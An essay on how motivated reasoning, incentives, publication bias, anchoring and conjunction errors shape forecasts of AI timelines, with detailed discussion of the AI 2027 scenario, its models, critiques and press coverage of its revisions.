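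The standard account is *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Kunda (1990). Kunda distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer and searches memory for facts and rules that support it. A student who wants to believe he will do well remembers more of his past successes than of his failures. Because he has reasons for his conclusion, he thinks he has been objective, and he doesn't notice that he would have remembered other things if he had wanted a different answer.

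Kunda also argued that people can't believe whatever they like. They need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they often have to accept conclusions they dislike when the arguments are strong. An article in The Argument mocks forecasters who reason "I hate AI, therefore it is not going to be economically impactful", but few people would accept such a bare argument, even from themselves. They need a more respectable reason to reach that conclusion, such as a doubt about the benchmark. Motivated reasoning is therefore easiest when the evidence is ambiguous or hidden, and much harder when anyone can try the model.

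Accuracy goals do seem to help. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In Philip Tetlock's studies, this expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information. But most of these participants had no reason to prefer one answer, whereas a forecaster with a public record expects scrutiny and also has an old forecast to defend.

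### Fearing short timelines and believing in them

When his timelines were getting longer, Kokotajlo said how nice that was psychologically. About a year later, in November 2026, he wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unfortunately" happen in 2027 after all, and that he was "scared, sad, and angry", as Mother Jones reported. His timelines would have stayed long if he believed whatever comforted him.

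He could still be showing confirmation bias, which requires a belief but not a wish. If he already expected fast progress, he might have accepted METR's report too readily because it matched his view, however much it upset him. By contrast, if an investor hopes for fast progress but doubts it is coming, confirmation bias would keep his timeline long and motivated reasoning would shorten it.

Kokotajlo's fear doesn't rule out all motivated reasoning. Someone can dread a disaster and still want to have been right about it, particularly after writing a famous scenario in which it happens.

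Motivated reasoning is harder to identify in most people, because they want their existing beliefs to be right. The founder of an AI company probably believed in fast progress before she had a financial stake in it. If she dismisses a disappointing result, her prior beliefs, confirmation bias and financial interest could each explain her reaction. Psychologists had this problem for decades. Kunda describes how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning as the effect of prior beliefs.

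### Thaler's test

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) designed an experiment that removed the influence of the prior. He asked roughly 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as crime, refugees and gun laws. For each question, participants gave their median, the number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below.

Participants then saw a message saying that the answer was above (or below) that number. The message came at random from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which had sent it and had to estimate the probability that it was True News.

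The participant has just named a value that he thinks the correct answer is equally likely to be above or below. By his account, then, True News and Fake News each have a one-half chance of sending "above". The likelihood ratio is 1, so a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from the message. The message also can't confirm a prior belief, since he leans neither way, so a prior can't explain why he would trust it more when it suits his politics.

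Participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The effect was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Thaler replicated it a year later in a new sample. People also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistaken beliefs more than true messages that corrected those beliefs.

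Thaler models a motive as an extra piece of evidence that doesn't exist:

log odds afterwards = log odds beforehand + log(likelihood ratio) + φ × m

Here m is how much more the person wants the claim to be true than false, and φ is how susceptible they are, which is zero for a perfect Bayesian. An imaginary likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for each welcome message and 1/1.2 for each unwelcome one would produce a nine-point gap around 50%. This is small compared with the ratios from METR's report or a major launch. But if the same factor applied to ten announcements in a row, it would move somebody from 50% to 86% without any real evidence.

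A second set of experiments bears directly on Kokotajlo's case. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2020), over 1,500 people judged messages on subjects such as childhood leukaemia survival and infant mortality, where nearly everybody hopes for the same answer. They trusted good news 0.2 points less than bad news, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The same method found an effect of 5.3 points for news that suited their party and 8.5 points for news that they had done better than expected on the experiment's questions.

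If forecasters are like these participants, their hopes and fears about AI should distort their timelines less than belonging to a camp or having a reputation to protect. That would fit someone who fears short timelines but defends them anyway. The comparison is loose, because the leukaemia figures concerned other people's children, while someone who expects AI to kill her is thinking about her own death.

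All of this evidence comes from general psychology. Researchers could run Thaler's test on AI forecasters by asking for their median guess at a benchmark score they haven't seen, then telling them that the real score is higher or lower. The test wouldn't work for the date of AGI, because nobody knows the true answer. Until someone runs it on AI forecasters, the evidence about their motives consists mostly of what they stand to gain.

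### Who has a stake in how fast AI looks

AI companies need investors, and Cory Doctorow, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), says the industry promises those investors that AI will do people's jobs and that the AI company will collect half of the salaries saved. A short timeline makes that promise more valuable. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "powerful AI" could arrive by 2027, and Eric Schmidt, an investor and former Google chief executive, expected AGI within three to five years.

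By that August, however, Fortune (2025) was reporting a retreat. Altman now called AGI "not a super-useful term", and Schmidt told Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. OpenAI wanted money in both periods, so its need for funds can't by itself explain why Altman's tone changed. Critics could have made the usual accusation of self-interest against company heads whichever way they spoke.

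In November 2026, Anthropic had reasons to want both a high and a low estimate of how much faster it was improving its models. According to KSL, it was preparing what might be the largest share offering ever, planned for the same month in which METR published. Investors might like to hear that the company's pace of improvement had doubled. But Amodei had just called for the industry to slow down, and Anthropic's own safety policy set a threshold at roughly a doubling. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, co-founder McCandlish said the work with METR had begun earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating. This makes it less likely that the company arranged the assessment for the offering, though investors could still be impressed by a secret too valuable to publish.

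Officials in Washington had political reasons to welcome slow AI progress. Days after GPT-5's launch, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued in a widely read post that fears of runaway AI were misguided. Fortune (2025) describes him as a longtime Silicon Valley investor. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, in which Obsolete's writer introduces his article for *MIT Technology Review*, quotes Sacks saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and his colleague Sriram Krishnan saying that imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". It groups their remarks with those of people who worry that regulation will smother the industry.

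GPT-5 performed close to the existing trend, so it could refute only forecasts of much faster progress. If "imminent" means within months, Krishnan had a point. But a modest model in 2025 is weak evidence about 2030, and a government needs a further argument to plan as if AGI were decades away. Someone who wants less regulation can easily miss the difference between saying that AGI is not months away and saying that it is decades away, because the first claim seems to justify the second.

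Sacks blames public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with a billion dollars behind it, according to Roytburg (2025) in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Safety organisations do have an interest in seeming necessary, because donors have less reason to pay for their work now if AI is decades away.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, argues that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, agrees that their campaign made the companies more powerful. Both may be right about the result, but that result would be odd evidence of motive, since most safety advocates wanted the opposite.

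Sceptics have reputations at stake too. When the AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, reminded readers that he had criticised the scenario from the start. He had, and he was entitled to point it out. But the same group moved its forecast for superhuman AI researchers back to 2027 a year later. A critic who treats the first revision as an admission of error should give the second some weight as well, and his long public record makes that harder. (Marcus is less extreme than his opponents sometimes suggest. He considers even ten or twenty years a short time to prepare.)

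METR, an evaluator that is supposed to be neutral, has some ties to AI companies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from these companies, but they give it access to models and free usage. Mother Jones also reports some less formal ties. A researcher who co-wrote METR's report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's updated policy would now require someone in that position to withdraw from the work. No METR employee held shares in the company. In May, METR had acknowledged that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies".

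It isn't obvious which way these ties would bias the estimate. Anthropic has mixed interests, so a wish to please the company wouldn't clearly favor a higher or lower number. METR's staff also care about AI risk, and a finding of rapid acceleration makes their work more important. A reader who can't tell the direction of any bias has reason to trust the estimate less, but no reason to replace 1.9 with a lower number.

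### Taylor's argument that short timelines are a scam

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor made the best-known case against the motives behind short timelines in "The AI timelines scam", an essay of 2019. Its main steps are these:

1. People who say that AI is coming soon attract more money and attention, so there is pressure to say it.
2. Some of them keep their reasons secret, on the ground that publishing would help others build dangerous AI sooner. Outsiders then can't check the reasons.
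3. AI professionals attack public sceptics such as Marcus, often by replying that everyone already knows the limitations he describes. This discourages scepticism without showing that he is wrong.
4. The distortion is large. In one survey, 73% of technology executives expected the singularity, a point of runaway machine intelligence, within ten years.
5. The technical arguments for AI arriving soon are weak. Therefore many people who believe them have been duped.

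The fifth step matters because the first four explain only how a false belief could have spread. A reader who finds the technical case convincing can accept all four and still keep a short timeline. Taylor said that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments had merit.

One critic objected that Taylor had looked for pressures on only one side. He thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about why people exaggerate how far away AI is. If so, the existence of such an essay has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Taylor answered that she couldn't have written the opposite essay without lying, and that courts hear cases from one side at a time and still find some stronger than others. Her defence is reasonable if someone then presents the other side.

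Other readers supplied parts of it. Researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, feared another bubble and thought long timelines more respectable. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had all said in public that human-level AI was far off. Many of the people arguing for short timelines worked at nonprofits or universities and had nothing to sell to investors. (One reply to this was that a think tank benefits from frightening technology as much as a company does, because people will want its advice.)

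Commenters also argued over the word "scam". Several objected to applying it to honest people with unconscious biases, and by Kunda's account motivated reasoners are usually honest in this sense. One commenter proposed a useful compromise on secrecy, in which someone who can't reveal her arguments still publishes her probabilities and says how much of her confidence comes from reasons she is withholding. METR did something similar in 2026. Its agreement let it disclose when a finding depended significantly on redacted material, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

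Events since 2019 have weakened step five. A commenter who had warned of a coming crash returned six years later to say that she had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical uses, and that the boosters had been right about the direction, "whatever their incentives". Her reversal shows that people with an obvious motive can be closer to the truth than the people who recognize that motive. It doesn't vindicate the shortest forecasts of the time, because AGI still hadn't arrived.

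### Which forecasts people get to hear

Published forecasts can lean towards early dates even if every forecaster is unbiased. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* lists several reasons. Someone who thinks AI is ten years away has more cause to write a book about it than someone who thinks it is a century away. People also join the field because they are optimistic about it, so the experts are partly self-selected. If ten authors who expect AI in different decades each write about the year 2050, those who expect it by then will mention it, while the others may not.

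Record-keeping adds to the problem. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. A collection of AI forecasts counted Kurzweil's side as a prediction but left out Kapor's.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of forecasters have a median before 2030 and that they are four times as likely to publish as the rest. Half of all published forecasts will then have a median before 2030. A reader who takes them as a sample of expert opinion will think short timelines are much more common than they are, even though no forecaster has reasoned badly. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys, where people answer whether or not they have something exciting to say, and estimated very roughly that the statements' medians were earlier by less than ten years. That evidence comes from AI forecasters, but it is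 old. Ten years was a modest correction when typical forecasts were decades long, but it would be absurd to apply it to a forecast of 2028.

Some published forecasts also spread more than others. *AI 2027* had an animated website and a popular video, while its authors' later median dates appeared in a footnote. A reader who saw only what spread would have thought that safety researchers agreed on a date around 2027. Some of these researchers defend giving near dates more attention, because people must act now if AI is coming soon but can prepare later if it isn't. One critic accepted this argument but replied that short forecasts spread because they are surprising, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if this gave them exactly the extra attention they deserve. He recommended correcting for the uneven attention before deciding how much to favour the urgent cases.

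Telling forecasters to be more objective would do nothing about any of this. Readers need forecasts from people who didn't volunteer them.

### Do forecasters expect AI in time to save them?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die, because they hope it will let them live on. They compared the dates in a collection of public predictions going back to 1950 with each predictor's life expectancy. The dates didn't cluster near the end of the predictors' lives, and more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction.

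This evidence comes from real AI forecasters and counts against the specific theory. It is less informative about a general wish to see AI in one's lifetime, because the forecast of a 35-year-old who honestly expects AI in 20 years will match that wish by coincidence. The theory also assumes that people look forward to AI. For those who fear it, the same wish to survive would favour later dates.

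### What a motive justifies

People with a motive to make a claim would often make it even if it were true, so a company head's strong incentive to exaggerate how near AI is doesn't show that AI is far away. Some motives also result from the belief itself. A person who became convinced that AI was near might well start a company or join a safety organisation, and so acquire a stake because of that belief.

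An insider's motives affect how much weight their claims deserve. Suppose an insider reports seeing unpublished results which show that AI will soon automate research. For illustration, assume that if this is true, any insider would say so 90% of the time. If it is false, an insider with nothing to gain might still say so 10% of the time, through honest error, and one who is raising money might say so 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 9 for the first insider and 1.5 for the second. A listener who initially gave the claim a 20% chance of being true should move to 69% after hearing it from the first insider, but only to 27% after hearing it from the second.

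The second listener discounts the report heavily but still raises her probability that the claim is true. To lower it, she would have to think the insider *more* likely to make the claim if it were false than if it were true. People who treat every optimistic statement from a company as a sign of trouble are implicitly assuming this, and they rarely have grounds for it.

The discount applies to claims she has to take on trust. If the insider releases the model and anyone can test it, the results don't depend on who owns the shares. Any worry about METR's social ties applies mainly to its reading of the redacted evidence.

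Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight, but that interest can be hard to identify. If OpenAI wanted to look fast in November 2026, its modest figures are more credible than a boast would have been, but they are less credible if it wanted to look slow because regulators were watching. An outsider can argue for either motive, which makes reasoning from motives weak. One forecaster suspected others of shortening their timelines because they wanted to live to see AGI, but later decided that the bias ran the other way. He concluded that guessing at people's motives was easy to justify but misleading, and that their arguments and track records were a better guide.

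## Anchoring on published dates and scenarios

A published date can influence a forecaster who has no stake in it and no earlier opinion to defend. Anchoring occurs when a number already in mind pulls a later estimate toward it, even if the number is uninformative.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the standard demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was above or below the number that came up. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't shrink the gap.

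People can also supply the anchor themselves. In the same paper, students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by far too little. A forecaster who starts from last year's median and adjusts it for this year's news could also adjust too little.

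Anchoring has replicated better than most findings in psychology. The Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people. In one, some participants considered whether Mount Everest was higher than 2,000 feet before estimating its height, and others considered whether it was lower than 45,500 feet. All four effects were larger than in the original study. But participants may have taken these numbers as hints, and the evidence is much weaker for numbers that people merely happen to see. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but Shanks and colleagues (2020) found little or no such effect.

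All this comes from general psychology, and a date for AGI differs from a number on a wheel because a date published by experienced forecasters is some evidence about AI. Moving towards it can therefore be reasonable. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind AI 2027, says his median for AGI moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. He may have learned from their arguments, or their dates may have come to seem normal. An estimate would look more like anchoring if it stayed near a date after the people who proposed that date had abandoned it for good reasons.

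### What a story adds to a number

A scenario gives readers a date and a way to picture how the prediction could come true. In an experiment by Lee Ross and colleagues (1977), people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained a later event in the patient's life, such as a suicide or a run for political office. Even after learning that the researchers had made up the event, people who had explained it thought it more likely than people who hadn't. Carroll (1978) found that merely imagining an event can have a similar effect. People who imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election gave him a better chance than people who imagined Gerald Ford winning.

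The effect depends on how easily people can imagine the event. Sherman and colleagues (1985) described an invented disease to students and asked them to imagine catching it. Students given familiar symptoms such as headaches thought they were more likely to catch it, while those given symptoms that were hard to picture thought they were less likely to. A well-told story about AI could make the future it describes seem more likely to readers, while an equally probable future that nobody has described well could seem unlikely.

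Adding detail to a story can also make it more convincing, even though it can't make the story more probable. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all, but people often judge the combination to be likelier, an error called the conjunction effect. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested this on 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination, which seemed likelier because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

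This evidence at least comes from forecasters, though not from AI forecasters. The effect also depends on how the question is worded. In a different problem in the same paper, about heart attacks, 65% of people made the error when asked for a percentage, compared with 25% when asked how many people out of 100.

Anchoring may help explain why people overestimate the probability of long stories. Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) let people bet either on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most preferred the second bet, although its chance of winning is 0.9⁷, or 48%. They seem to have started from 90% and not adjusted down far enough.

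An AI scenario works like the second bag. Suppose a reader gives each step of a story loosely based on AI 2027 an 80% chance, *given* that the earlier steps happened on time. The 80% figure is invented and rather generous.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents begin to work like junior employees in 2025 | 80% | 80% |
| AI makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in 2026 | 80% | 64% |
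| China steals a leading American model | 80% | 51% |
| AI takes over coding at the leading company in 2027 | 80% | 41% |
| Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 | 80% | 33% |

Each of the scenario's five steps is likely, but the whole scenario probably won't happen. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 33%. At 70% each, it is 17%. Removing the theft, which adds a lot of drama but isn't needed for the last two steps, would raise the 33% to 41%.

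Sceptics can make the opposite mistake of treating 33% as the total chance of superintelligence by the end of 2027, when it is only the chance of this particular path. Superintelligence could also arrive by then if one of the other steps fails. If the chance of that is 10% whenever the scenario fails, the total is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.10, or about 39%. Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps gives the chance of the whole scenario, which is only a lower bound on the chance of its final event.

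The dates need a separate correction because a story built from the most likely next steps tends to finish early. A stage can take much longer than its most likely duration, but it can't take less than zero time. Suppose each of five stages has a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking twelve. A writer who always chooses the most likely duration will finish the story in 15 months. The average is 28.5 months, and the chance that all five stages go as quickly as the writer assumed is only 3%.

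### AI 2027 and its several dates

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its systems automate AI research and become superintelligent in 2027. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people. In one ending AI kills everyone, and in the other a slowdown prevents this.

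Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his colleagues hadn't seen good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

When the group began its first draft in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, as it had been since December 2022. By publication in April 2025, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written for the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander said the story stayed in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it "would be annoying". Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that AI advances faster in it than in about four out of five possible futures.

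The date in the title was therefore defensible as a mode, the single most likely year, but it had started as a median and was kept partly because rewriting the scenario would have taken a lot of work. Both endings also start from roughly the same premises, so readers could choose between a good and a bad outcome but not between a fast and a slow arrival. AI 2027 gave readers a story with only one date, although it described that story as one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that with unlimited time the team would have portrayed a whole range of them.

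### The delay that newspapers reported

The group released its rebuilt model at the end of December 2025. The following week, the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had rolled back his timeline. The article, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, put autonomous coding in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave the same 2034 date and described a delay of about three years.

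Both articles mentioned that 2027 had been the most likely year, but then compared it with a different kind of number. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explained that several newspapers had compared the group's old mode with the new model's result "with median parameters". The modellers get that result by setting every input to its median and running the model once. It can differ a lot from the median forecast. Suppose two stages must follow one another, and each is equally likely to take one, two or six years. With both stages at their medians, the wait is four years, but the median wait across all nine combinations is seven.

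The newspapers also attributed the dates on the group's website to Kokotajlo, but its default display used Lifland's inputs. The changes are smaller if you compare each person's forecast with his own earlier one.

| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence in the story, against the new date in the press | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2½ years |
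| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3½ years |

Both men had moved their forecasts later, so the newspapers had the direction right. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently, which made the mistake easy to make. In November it had added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 was the mode, but by then the scenario had been circulating for seven months. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), one of the authors said they had written to every publication. Only one replied, and it denied making an error.

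*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explained that the revision came mainly from changes to the model, but a reader of these articles could easily have taken it as news about AI. A headline about a delay also makes sense only to someone who has already accepted 2027 as the starting point. In 2018, Kokotajlo entered a forecast on Metaculus that he now reads as implying a median of about 2070, almost four decades later than the forecast he made in January 2026. In November 2020, he gave an even chance that the "point of no return" would come by 2030, so by one reading his January 2026 forecast put him roughly back where he had been five years before.

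### Ahead of the scenario or behind it

People also began to describe new evidence by comparing it with the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". A commenter on the group's correction thought Claude 4.5 resembled Agent-1, the fictional model that the scenario describes as a scatterbrained employee in early 2026. A year later, the group described the speed-up implied by METR's report as five months ahead of the scenario. This is narrative anchoring, a descriptive label for how a published story and its dates can influence the way people read later events.

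Such comparisons can mislead people about which way to update. Suppose AI is progressing at two-thirds of the scenario's pace. If the scenario takes 33 months from April 2025 to reach superintelligence, a crude straight-line calculation gives about 50 months for the real world, or mid-2029. A forecaster whose median had been 2040 should treat this as a reason to shorten her timeline considerably, even though the headline would be that AI is "behind schedule".

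The authors give a good reason for accepting this risk. Forecasts about AI are often too vague to be proven wrong. They made specific claims and invited others to disagree publicly, which made it possible to check who was right. They also offered prizes for rival scenarios. Without their dates, nobody could have said that progress in late 2025 was slower than they had described, and they might never have had to explain the difference.

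They also say that describing a whole scenario can make people realise that a possibility is more or less likely than they thought. That may be true, but the imagination experiments suggest that a vivid story more often makes its events seem more likely. Hirt and Markman (1995) found that explaining a plausible alternative partly reduced the bias of people who had already explained one outcome. A reader of AI 2027 could therefore spend an hour on a story in which people are still the bottleneck in AI research in 2035, and ask what would have to happen for it to come true.

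Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of optimising around a single date. They compare this to military planning for a war over Taiwan, which is worthwhile even if the war is unlikely. They also warn against anchoring on comfortable futures that merely seem probable. Even a government that has never read AI 2027 has a default scenario, usually that next year will resemble this year, and it may never have written down its dates.

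Researchers could measure the effect by giving one group of forecasters the original story and another the same story with its dates moved ten years later. If the forecasters knew that a coin flip had decided which version they got, they would have no reason to treat the dates as evidence, and any difference between the groups' medians would be due to anchoring. Without such an experiment, the evidence that the story shifted anyone's timeline is circumstantial.

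### How much of the 2027 date came from the data

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model alongside the story, and readers had reason to think it supported the date. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that the model's early date came largely from the shape of the curves its authors had chosen.

The main target was a "superexponential" curve, on which METR's 80% time horizon doubles faster each time. The model began with a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. After n doublings, the time elapsed is

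4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n becomes, this never exceeds 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value and whatever level the forecaster requires. Of the two main forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic had required a horizon of one and a half months of human work for a "superhuman coder", and Lifland had required ten years. The formula makes this difference much less important, as a calculation in working hours shows.

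| Starting horizon and requirement | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| From 15 minutes to 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| From 15 minutes to 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| From 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

The last row is a deliberately absurd case: an AI that starts out sixty billion times worse would be delayed by only 16 months. One reader tried this on the full simulation, which also included other curves. The most likely date was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

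The model gave curves of this type a weight of about 45% but did not allow for uncertainty about the 10%. It also assumed on every curve that AI would increasingly speed up research, which brought the dates forward again. To show how little the data constrained the forecast, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 points. Both fitted well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

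A second, more complicated version of the model started from the date when AI would master RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to the scores, but in the code each forecaster entered a date directly. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed those dates, though they differed substantially from it. The critic also found that a graph on the scenario's website had not come from the model. People had been plotting new models on that graph to see whether AI was on track, and Lifland agreed that it wasn't representative.

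In a reply later that year, the authors disagreed with most of the critique but thanked its author and paid $500 for the errors it had exposed. They corrected those errors, others that Peter Johnson had found, and a few they had found themselves. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The one direct fix to a mistake titotal had identified accounted for about nine months of the shift in the median.

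They defended the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, and a plain exponential never reaches infinity. They also thought very long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that could manage a thousand-year project would need little extra skill to manage a two-thousand-year one. They agreed that many curves fit the past data, but thought a flawed model plus intuition was better than intuition alone.

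Their argument supports some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish that each doubling should be 10% quicker, or that this should start at 15 minutes. The critique was right that the early date depended on assumptions the data couldn't check. It didn't show that 2027 was wrong, since the same lack of data means that a slower curve also rests on judgement. (By November 2026, the group again thought the automation of AI research likely in 2027, for different reasons.)

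Building a different model can show how much a date depends on a model's form. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used 8 parameters, where the AI Futures Project's rebuilt model has 33. Its author thought the larger model was far too sensitive to time horizons, and so complex that it was harder to understand and easier to overfit. The simpler model gave a later date than the scenario, but most of its simulations still produced at least a thousandfold gain in AI efficiency by 2035. So the exact year depends heavily on the model, while the expectation of very capable AI by the mid-2030s held under at least this change of method.

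The modellers' past forecasts give only mixed support to the suspicion that they chose their assumptions to reach a year they already believed in. Lifland expected a later date than the early versions of the model gave, and moved his median from 2035 to 2032 partly because of them. Kokotajlo moved to a later date, from 2027 to 2028, and said the main reason was the argument behind the second version. If both had simply been anchored on 2027, Kokotajlo shouldn't have moved away from it.

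### Dates that depend on how someone asks

The form of a survey question can affect the answer even when the question doesn't suggest a date for AGI. Researchers can ask for the probability that AI reaches a milestone by a given year, or for the year by which the probability reaches a given level. Someone with a settled timeline would give consistent answers, because both are points on the same probability curve. But a person might say "30%" when asked about 2040 and "2038" when asked for the year at which the chance reaches 50%. These answers conflict because the chance by 2040 can't be lower than the chance by 2038.

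AI Impacts (2017) found that people asked to give a probability for a stated year consistently made later forecasts than people asked to give a year for a stated probability. The difference appeared in a 2016 survey of AI experts and in the preparation for it, and workers recruited online showed the same pattern. AI Impacts called the evidence modest and didn't know which question gave more reliable answers. The AI Futures modellers cite very large effects of the same wording change in the 2023 survey as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the subject.

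Anchoring could be part of the explanation, since one question puts a year in people's minds and the other a probability, but the surveys don't test that. If one survey asks for probabilities and the next for years, a reporter could make a mistake like the newspapers' and announce that experts now expect AI sooner when only the question has changed.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

According to a familiar joke, human-level AI has been 20 years away for decades. More than a third of the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala analysed gave dates 15 to 25 years ahead, which lends the joke some support. Sarma and colleagues call this "moving horizon" bias, but caution that the finding comes from a limited dataset. Most of the pattern also comes from different people writing at different times, so it doesn't show that any one of them kept postponing the date.

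Even a forecaster who postpones her predicted date for AGI every year may be reasoning correctly. Suppose she thinks AGI has a 4% chance of arriving in any year in which it hasn't already arrived. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after 17 years is 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%, so her median is 17 years away. If a year passes without AGI and her 4% stays the same, her median is still 17 years away, so her predicted date moves back a year without any bias. She would be making a mistake only if something she learned during the year should have changed the 4%.

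Recent forecasts don't fit the joke well. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median wait on Metaculus fell from about 50 years in 2020 to about seven in early 2026. Kokotajlo's wait fell from about 50 years in 2018 to two or three in January 2025, then grew to almost five by January 2026, so someone who looked only at the last year would see the opposite of the eight-year trend.

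## Updating too much or too little

A forecaster can move a timeline in the right direction after an announcement but move it too far or not far enough. In laboratory experiments, people usually react too little to new information, while prices in financial markets often swing more than the news seems to justify. Much of the research on the size of updates tries to explain both errors.

### Strength and weight

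*The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) distinguishes the strength of evidence, or how extreme it looks, from its weight, or how reliable it is. A glowing reference letter is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer hardly knows the candidate. The paper argues that people respond mainly to strength, so they are overconfident when striking evidence has little weight and underconfident when unremarkable evidence has a lot.

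Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but an observer doesn't know which side. Each head is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as likely if the coin favours heads, and each tail cancels one head. Three heads in three spins therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4. So do ten heads in 17 spins, which also include three more heads than tails. Either result should raise the observer's confidence that the coin favours heads from 50% to 77%. Most people would find the first more convincing, since every spin came up heads.

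A launch demonstration is often like getting three heads in three coin flips, and a long run of models that each do slightly better than expected is like getting ten heads in 17. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 looked extreme, but its very wide error bars should have limited its effect on anyone's timeline.

### Weak news and strong news

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) starts from a similar idea, that people usually know which way a piece of news points but are less sure how informative it is. If they treat all news as moderately informative, they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news.

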